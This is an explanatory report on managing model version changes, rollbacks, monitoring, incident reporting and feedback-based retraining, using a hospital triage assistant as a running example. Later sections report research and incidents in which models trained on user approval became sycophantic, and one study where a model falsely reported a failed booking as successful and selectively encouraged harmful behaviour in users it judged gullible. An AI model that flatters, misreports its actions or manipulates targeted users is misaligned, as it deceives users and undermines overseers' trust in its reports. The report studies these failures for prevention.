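| Google Gemini API | Advance notice of unspecified length | Some fail and some go to a newer model |
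| Google Cloud | Google announces a date after releasing a successor and blocks new access a month before it | They usually fail |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft emails customers and publishes dates | They fail or go to a newer version, depending on the customer's setting |

OpenAI's six months would leave the hospital about 16 weeks to go back to the old model after the ten weeks it needs for an update. But OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Every retirement date Anthropic has set since December 2025 came 60 to 62 days after the notice, which is little more than its minimum and too short for the hospital. Anthropic also helps with planning by publishing a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model, usually a year after release.

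All these periods can be shorter in an emergency. OpenAI may use a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft may retire a model early because of security or compliance problems.

On the Gemini API, a deployer that requests a specific version may still be switched to another. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it announced in its release notes that requests for that model now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For a deployer that missed the announcement, this was in effect a silent update, because its software kept working with the old model name.

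Google has since announced a similar change for a larger model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google gave two weeks' notice, about two months after releasing Argon. It warned that Carbon may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which can make each answer slower and more expensive.

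Testing the recommended replacement early does not always help either. In June 2026, Google recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to users of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1 December, it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, and warned of changes that could break users' software. A deployer that tested the recommended model that summer would have had to switch to it before December to avoid being moved to a model it had not tested.

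The same model may stay available longer through another service. In November, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models its cloud service supported, more than a month after the Gemini API had stopped offering it. The hospital therefore has to check the terms of both the service it buys from and the company that trained the model.

Automatic replacement suits a chatbot that suggests recipes, where an interruption is worse than a slightly different answer. When a model labels messages by urgency, it is safer for it to stop with an error, as long as nurses are ready to sort the messages by hand, because a changed label is easier to miss than an error message. On Azure, Microsoft lets customers upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, upgrade automatically when their current version expires, or turn off automatic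 upgrades. A hospital that turns them off has to record the retirement date and switch versions itself.

### Keeping the old version or moving early

The main reason to stay on an old version is that its faults are known. The hospital has tests for them, and the nurses have learned to watch for them. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a post on a Google forum, a customer whose system relies on the model's output for strict decisions wrote that even minor changes would put the whole system at risk. However, the customer was using a preview model. OpenAI advises against using its own previews for critical work because it may retire them at short notice.

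An old version becomes less safe while the hospital waits, because attackers find new ways to exploit it and Anthropic gives no further updates to models it classes as legacy. If the hospital skips several versions, it also eventually has to handle all their changes at once, by a deadline. Most of the open-source projects in Kim's study missed their deadlines.

The hospital can reduce both risks by starting to test a likely successor when it comes out, while its patients stay on the old version. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Opus 5.5 had been available since 22 September, so a deployer that began testing it then had four months instead of 60 days. That is enough for the hospital's ten weeks and a further seven in which it could go back to the old version.

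Deployers cannot always test a replacement model early. Microsoft says that replacements in its government cloud become available about 30 days before the old version retires. A public hospital using that cloud whose tests normally take longer would have to shorten them, negotiate an extension or have another tested model ready.

### What a rollback needs

A rollback is quick only if the old version is still running and the hospital can still reach it. After Google's change in October, a deployer that tried to return from Gemini 3.8 Flash to 3.7 Flash by changing the model name in its requests would still have received 3.8 Flash. The hospital should therefore check the version identifier in the responses after any rollback. It should also have a fallback for once the old version is retired, such as another company's model that has passed the same tests, or nurses who sort messages by hand.

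If the hospital returns to an earlier model version, it also has to restore the instructions used with that version. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, expect, without measuring it, that rewriting instructions for a new model can take as much work as writing them for a new application. Instructions adapted to the new version may therefore work badly with the old one. The hospital should save each model version with the instructions, settings and search configuration that passed its tests, and restore them as a set.

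Settings can also make a rollback fail, though less obviously. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature setting other than the default, and the latest version of its API rejects the setting for every model. If the hospital had set the temperature to zero on an old model, it would have to remove the setting to upgrade. To get the old behaviour back, it would have to restore the setting and use an older version of the API.

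The hospital should also keep these materials on its own computers. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tools and for a feature that stored customers' instructions. A hospital that kept its only copies there could have lost the ability to restore and test an old version.

The old version must still be able to read data that the new version has written. Suppose the friendlier model introduces a third label, "urgent today", and the hospital adapts its records software. After a rollback, the old version may be unable to handle a conversation that carries this label. The simplest precaution is to change the model first and add new labels or formats only after the rollback period has ended.

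Finally, somebody has to be able to order the rollback. Microsoft advises customers who are upgrading models to keep an inventory that lists each system's model version, upgrade policy, fallback and owner. The hospital should name a person for every shift, such as the senior nurse on duty, who can switch versions without calling a meeting or proving that the model is at fault. If the alarm sounds at two in the morning, running the old version for a few hours does little harm, even if the alarm turns out to be due to chance. Clinical and technical staff can decide the next day whether to resume the release.

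Switching back to the old version protects later patients but doesn't correct replies already sent. If the hospital group discovers a fault after three days at 1% of traffic, the new version has handled about 6,000 requests. Staff have to find these requests by version identifier, review them starting with those the assistant labelled routine, and contact any patient who should have received urgent care.

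## Watching the system in use and reporting problems back

Once every clinic has switched to the friendlier model, the hospital can no longer compare it with the old version on the same day. It has to spot trouble in daily use, where it sees some of the signs and the developer sees others. Rao and colleagues, in their survey for NIST (published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4), sort monitoring into six categories. Applied to the hospital's assistant, they divide roughly like this:

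| Category | What the developer can measure | What the hospital can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Scores on its own tests | Missed emergencies and nurses' corrections |
| Operational: is the service consistent? | Server errors, routing and load | Slow or failed requests, and drafts that the records software rejects |
| Human factors: is it clear to people and of high quality? | Ratings that customers pass on | Complaints, and how often nurses send drafts unread |
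| Security: is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attacks that recur across customers | Patients' messages with hidden instructions |
| Compliance: does it follow laws and rules? | Breaches of its usage policy | Disclosures of patients' data |
| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Patterns across many deployers | Whether some groups of patients wait longer |

### What practitioners said gets in the way

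NIST's study collects expert opinion. In April and May 2025, its staff held three online workshops, one for 33 federal employees, one for 26 invited outside experts and one for a group of 157. They also gathered 87 papers, and reviewers sorted statements from both sources by category and by type of obstacle. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. The counts measure what people chose to discuss, which may differ from what most often prevents them from monitoring systems.

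The participants' broadest complaint was that they had no agreed methods. Some did not know what to measure, and one was unsure what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. The correct answers needed to check the system's output are often late, expensive or missing. The hospital has this problem too, since it may not learn that a message marked "routine" was urgent until the patient arrives in an ambulance.

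Companies also share information poorly with each other, and participants saw little incentive for anyone to report incidents. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a developer's promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names does not always protect privacy, since the time and details of an incident can be enough to identify someone.

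Computing, human review and qualified staff also cost money. Asking users for feedback may cost little, but one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

Rao and colleagues list "who monitors?" as an open question. Participants asked who should watch the system and who should repair it, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The hospital and its developer can settle these questions in their agreement, but small deployers often cannot. Participants also worried about leaving the checking to end users, and noted that outside evaluators usually test a system only once. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that laws and standards usually give the main responsibility to the organisations that develop or deploy a system, though none of them can see every sign of harm.

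### Which part of the system changed?

Suppose nurses start correcting more labels than usual. Patients may be writing about different things, the hospital may have changed its guidelines, or the developer may have changed the model or the software serving it. To narrow down the cause, the hospital can run fixed probe questions on a schedule, sending one set to the model alone, without the hospital's instructions, and another through the whole assistant. It can also track simple facts about incoming messages, such as their length, language and topic.

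| Model-only probes | Whole-assistant probes | Incoming messages | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Steady | The model or the software serving it |
| Steady | Changed | Steady | The hospital's instructions, guidelines or search |
| Steady | Steady | Changed | Patients' needs or habits |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Nurses' habits, or a fault that the probes do not cover |

Several of these can happen at once, so staff can use the table only to decide where to look first. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring techniques, cautions that detecting drift does not establish its cause or its consequences. For the top row, Chishti and colleagues point out that a deployer can hardly tell new weights from a new safety policy or serving system. The hospital therefore has to ask the developer what changed.

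A control chart helps staff tell a real change from daily variation. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a value falls outside limits around its usual average. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the typical limits as three standard deviations above and below that average, a range that contains 99.73% of values when nothing has changed. If nurses normally correct the labels on 80 of 2,000 messages a day (4%), the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8 and the limits are about 54 and 106 corrections a day.

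This chart is slow to catch small changes. If corrections rise to 90 a day, only about 4% of days will exceed the upper limit, so the alarm will take nearly four weeks on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the deviations instead, which makes it good at catching subtle, gradual changes, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) explains. The hospital could update a running total each day:

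new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's corrections − 85)

The 85 is halfway between the normal 80 and the 90 the hospital wants to detect. While corrections average 80 a day, the total keeps falling back to zero. If they average 90, the total grows by about 5 a day and reaches an alarm level of 44, or five standard deviations, in about nine days. Real counts usually vary more than this formula assumes, because Mondays are busier than Fridays, so the hospital should set its limits from its own past data.

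### Detecting a changed model from single words

Running a long test every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap alternative that uses only the first word (strictly, token) of each answer. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first words are almost exactly tied for most likely. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences decide the tie, so repeated runs produce different first words. Even a slight change to the model's weights tends to break the tie, so that every run produces the same first word.

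The method has five steps:

1. Send many very short prompts to the model, three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that give more than one first word.
2. Pick five of these prompts, send each 50 times, and record how often each word comes first.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. For each prompt, calculate the distance between the old and new shares, and average the five distances.
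5. Report a change if the average moves from below 0.5 to above it and stays there. In the live trial, it had to stay below for at least four days and then above for as long.

The distance for each prompt is

distance = ½ × sum over words of |old share − new share|

If two words each came first half the time and one of them now always does, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. An unchanged prompt will also produce a distance of 0.5 a quarter of the time, because all three runs happen to give the same word. The method uses several prompts because all five will do this in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks.

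Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues first tried the method on nine small open models that they had altered slightly, for example by further training or by deleting some weights. When the method compared an altered model with an unaltered one, it scored the altered one higher about 90% of the time. Hourly checks at this level would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For the best competing method that also used only the model's outputs, the figure was 61% at the same cost and 88% at $67 a year.

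They then checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes, showing that the host had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven lack direct confirmation.

Some of the same researchers also found signs of silent updates in a longer trial, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). They checked 189 services hourly for more than four months, using the word probabilities that some hosts return with an answer. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, and none in the 19 OpenAI services. When they asked hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

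The hospital may be unable to use either method. Only 23% of the services that the 2025 study could reach returned probabilities. The first-word method found border inputs on at most 78% of the services tested, all of them cheap, and it fails if the host hides the start of the model's reasoning. It also needs a temperature close to zero, which Anthropic's newer models do not allow. A third approach avoids these limits by comparing features of longer answers, such as tone and range of vocabulary. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) could tell different models apart this way, but an update to a single model usually makes a smaller difference than switching models.

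All these methods can detect a change without showing whether it matters to patients. They can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, one first-word check of 15 requests will miss it 89% of the time.

### How Anthropic's three faults stayed hidden

A fault at exactly that rate began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this fault and two others that overlapped with it:

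| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers for 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and for 16% in the worst hour | Fix released from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A bug in the compiler, the software that prepares the model's program for its chips | 25–26 August | The system sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Rolled back on 4 and 12 September |

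Users began to report poorer answers in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from the usual mix of complaints. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread work across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

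Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first. The tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. An older workaround had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

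Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users who discuss private matters, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they needed to reproduce.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its serving software. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty word-selection step with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to develop better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and it still asks users to send reports.

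The first repair for misrouting came 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September, Anthropic told customers in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations. A deployer that waited for such a notice would have had five weeks of affected answers to review. The faults also differed by service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. Running the same probes through two services can therefore help a deployer tell a serving fault from new weights, though at rates this low it would need thousands of probes.

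Human reports matter in other cases too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

### One report, from the patient to the authorities

Suppose a patient asks to move an appointment and mentions a tight chest on the stairs. The assistant labels the message routine, a nurse reads it the next day, and by then the patient is in intensive care. The patient's daughter complains to the clinic. Her report could travel as follows:

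1. The clinic records the complaint with the time of the message, the label it received and who read it.
2. The hospital's safety team looks for similar messages that the assistant labelled routine and contacts those patients.
3. Technical staff find the logged request, rerun it several times on the current version and, if it is still available, on the old one, and check the probe results.
4. The hospital writes an invented message that triggers the same fault. It sends this to the developer with the version identifier, the settings and the failure rate, so that no patient data leaves the hospital.
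5. The developer reproduces the fault, finds out whether other customers have it, and tells the hospital the cause and a safe workaround. It may also use the example in later training.
6. Each of them checks whether the law requires a report to an authority.

An invented message may not reproduce the fault, because the cause could be some detail of the original. If it doesn't, the hospital needs the patient's consent or another legal basis to share more.

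The law currently rarely requires step 6. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, including those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, so the patient's case would probably count. But the article applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice accompanying draft guidance on these reports, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the high-risk rules have since been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

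California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. According to Sidhu and colleagues, both laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. A mislabelled message would almost certainly not qualify. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the starting date and deadline for New York.

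| Law | Who must report | What | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 10 days if someone dies, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, otherwise 15 days | Due with the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system, to the provider and then the authorities | Serious incidents | Immediately | Due with the high-risk rules |
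| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
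| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

A deployer therefore has no duty to report under the two American laws. Under the EU's rules, a hospital that uses a vendor's finished assistant will have to tell the vendor about an incident at once, then the authorities, and make the full report itself if it cannot reach the vendor. The hospital in the example probably counts as the provider of its own assistant, so it will have to report under Article 73 in any case. A&O Shearman explains that banks and other financial firms already report major computer incidents under another EU law, and that they will need to file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

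Developers of the largest models already have a duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider such a report an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

If the nurse had caught the wrong label in time, the EU rules would not require a report, because they mainly cover harm that has happened. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting such near misses in AI, although other high-risk fields collect them routinely.

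### Pooling many small reports

If 30 hospitals each see one wrong label a month, each error looks like bad luck, and nobody notices a pattern unless someone puts the reports together. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people who use or are affected by a particular system report bad experiences to an administrator, who combines the reports over time and acts when they show a pattern. The proposal draws partly on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which an unusual number of reports of one condition prompts further investigation.

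The administrator of a reporting scheme could be the developer, a deployer or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a hospital system collects clinicians' comments on a tool that writes up appointments, along with their edits to its write-ups. If the reports show that the tool tends to make errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital tells the developer and warns its clinicians. Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. Public incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they contain little information about how any one system behaves.

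Without a formal channel for reporting problems, people complain on social media. Such complaints drew attention to the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update because the fault affected many people and made for funny or alarming posts. Few people would share a story about a tool that confuses two dosing schedules, and a fault that affects only a small group may never attract attention.

A low count of pooled reports may mean that a system is safe, or that people do not know they can report problems or find it too much trouble. Counts also depend on how much a system is used. A system with ten reports from 50,000 messages has twice the reporting rate of one with forty reports from 400,000. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in American crash reports for automated vehicles, which do not adjust for distance driven.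 Several reports may also describe one crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of messages would only partly correct comparisons between hospitals, because a hospital that encourages its nurses to report problems would still look worse than one that does not. A hospital association could use pooled reports to find faults and write new test cases for its shared suite. It would have to run that suite on each developer's model to decide which is safer.

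## Turning user and deployer feedback into changed behaviour

A reported fault can still cause harm until someone changes the system. The hospital and the developer can choose from five kinds of repair, and the hospital can make the quickest ones itself.

### Five repairs, from quickest to slowest

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Who can make it | Time | How far the effects spread | What to retest |
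|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | Hospital | Hours | Every message the assistant handles | The whole regression suite |
| Correct a reference document | Hospital | Hours, once clinicians approve the text | Messages for which the search retrieves that document | Questions on that topic and on similar ones |
| Add or adjust a filter | Hospital for its own assistant, developer for all customers | Days | Messages that the filter catches, rightly or wrongly | Messages it should catch, and similar ones it should let through |
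| Fine-tune the model | Developer, or the hospital if the developer offers this | Weeks | Possibly any behaviour | The whole suite, a replay test, and general abilities and safety |
| Retrain the model | Developer | Months | Any behaviour, for every customer | Everything, followed by a staged release |

Fine-tuning trains the existing weights a little further, while retraining repeats much of the training, usually to produce the next model version.

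A filter is a separate program that checks a message or a draft and can block or redirect it. The hospital could send every message that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, whatever label the model gives it. The filter would also catch "my chest pain has gone, thank you", but staff can remove it at any time without changing the model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes such a filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. A small separate model scored each moment in the user's typing, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

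Instructions are quick to change but don't always work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they affect a model's outputs less than further training does. Developers therefore often use new instructions to limit a fault while they prepare a slower fix.

### From a complaint to a cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows a harmless fault through most of these repairs. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that it used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. This did not seem serious, so they left it. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff checked where it was concentrated. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to contain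 one as any other response.

Staff then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate when that personality wasn't in use. One likely reason it spread is that developers reuse a model's outputs as later training examples, so a habit rewarded in one setting can reach others.

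OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. It had the same habit, so they added an instruction against it to Codex, the company's coding agent. A fix to training can come too late for the next version, so the deployer may need a temporary fix for longer than it expects.

The hospital can't inspect rewards, but it can find out which of its own repairs might work. Take the message that asked to move an appointment and mentioned a tight chest on the stairs, which the assistant labelled routine. Staff change one thing at a time and rerun the message about 20 times:

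1. They delete the request about the appointment. If the label changes to urgent, the model was probably labelling the main request and overlooking the symptom.
2. They paste the guideline on chest symptoms into the request. If that corrects the label, the search had failed to find the guideline.
3. They read the model's raw output. If it contains "urgent" and the records show "routine", the fault is in the hospital's ordinary software.
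4. They try clearer instructions. If no wording helps without spoiling other cases, they send the fault to the developer.

Suppose the label changes in the first check. Staff add an instruction to label each message by its most serious symptom, wherever it appears. They also write 40 test messages: 20 with a real symptom inside a routine request, and 20 with a harmless mention, such as a question about parking for a chest X-ray. They use half of each kind while wording the instruction and save the rest for a final check.

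The new instruction catches the missed emergencies, but in the replay test the share of messages labelled urgent rises from 5% to 9%. At 2,000 messages a day, nurses would have 80 more to read immediately, which could delay their response to real emergencies. Staff narrow the wording, run the whole test suite again and add all 40 messages to it. If the developer later fixes the model itself, the hospital can use those messages to check whether it still needs the instruction.

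OpenAI also turned failures into tests in October 2025, when it built new evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health around cases its models had not yet handled well. OpenAI reported that, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

### How approval can mislead training

Diagnosing faults one by one is slow, so developers also train models on users' reactions in bulk. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. How well this works depends on the quality of the ratings, and people often approve of bad answers.

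Users can prefer bad answers. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how 11 models respond to personal dilemmas. The models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they themselves were right.

Other bad answers look good because the user can't see what happened. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small model learn each night from the reactions of simulated customers. In a customer-service test, the customers saw only the conversation, not whether the model had completed their task. The program read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose as good examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Similarly, a patient at the hospital who thanks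 the clinic for a friendly reply can't know that the urgency label was wrong.

A small preference for flattery can grow over repeated training. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter and 80% are frank. Users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the frank ones, and each round of training reweights the two kinds by approval. The odds of flattery, meaning the ratio of flattering to frank answers, then grow 1.2-fold each round:

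new odds = old odds × 0.6 / 0.5

| Rounds of training | Flattering answers | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 53.8% |
| 10 | 61% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 91% | 59.1% |

Approval rises every time, so a developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress. A second reward that favoured frank answers by a factor of 1.2 would cancel the effect and keep flattery at 20%. If the developer then weakened that reward, flattery would start to grow again.

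A model can also learn to flatter only some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to report that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user could not see the error. In therapy-style chats, the researchers set 2% of users to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The researchers had written clues to gullibility into the users' backgrounds, so the experiment shows that such targeting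 is possible but does not measure how often it happens.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

In the invented example, users' tastes stay the same, but a real model can also change the people who supply its next training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower may default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model, the new version will learn partly from defaults that earlier predictions helped to cause.

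Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining settles down, if each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced. They proved that it converges on a single model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how much a small change in the data or the model can alter the direction in which training adjusts the model. In plain terms, people must react only mildly to a new model, relative to how clearly the data identify one best fit.

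Each round multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle on a model. For example, a clinic might publish a forecast of whether its walk-in hour will be busy. If patients stay away when it predicts a crowd and come when it predicts a quiet hour, every forecast is wrong, and each retraining reverses the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar abstract example.

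Retraining can settle on a bad model. In the flattery example, it settles at almost 100% flattery. Perdomo and colleagues show that the model retraining settles on can differ from the one with the lowest error, though the two are close when the data shift little.

Their condition also requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which the losses used to train large neural networks do not have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the theory so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. But it deals with classifiers, so a developer that trains a chatbot on approval can't rely on either result to guarantee that the process settles.

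### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of these problems in a widely used product. The update added a reward for users' approval, which apparently helped to weaken an older reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI also wanted the update to make better use of newer data and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

The tests before release were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The trial with a small number of users measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the new reward reinforced. Expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than these concerns and released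 the model.

The rest took just over a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff watched early use and users' feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its instructions to limit the harm.
- On Monday 28 April, they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.
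- On 29 April, the company published a short account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).
- On 2 May, it published the longer one.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, it also described the new reward, the testers' doubts and its decision to release anyway. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, because the testers' complaint was too vague to point to a particular fault, and a company that stopped every update that felt slightly off would release very few.

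The exact cause is still uncertain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes two OpenAI employees. A model designer blamed unintended effects of the instructions the update launched with, and the head of model behaviour said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that separates these influences.

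OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Most importantly for deployers, it promised to announce even small changes, along with their known limitations.

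### What OpenAI has done since

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In its prepared tests, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it. In early trials with real traffic, OpenAI found 69% less sycophancy in responses to free users and 75% less in responses to paying users. A model can learn to satisfy the program that scores it, so outside tests are useful. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions two such tests. One found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the other found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

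Flattery has remained a problem in ChatGPT. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in the free and cheapest versions to reduce "excessively flattering" language, and this time the release notes mentioned the change. Two weeks earlier, according to Tom's Guide, Arizona's attorney general had sued the company, alleging that OpenAI hid features that make ChatGPT flatter people so they keep using it. At least 13 other lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends.

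### Products that learn from live use

Meta has published an unusually clear measurement of the trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to win "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. They varied the weight on Love while keeping the rewards for helpfulness and safety the same, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

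| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users had often given hearts to friendly farewells, so the model began to say goodbye, sometimes in one reply after another. Safety scores also fell for both trained versions. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, a small gain compared with the 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

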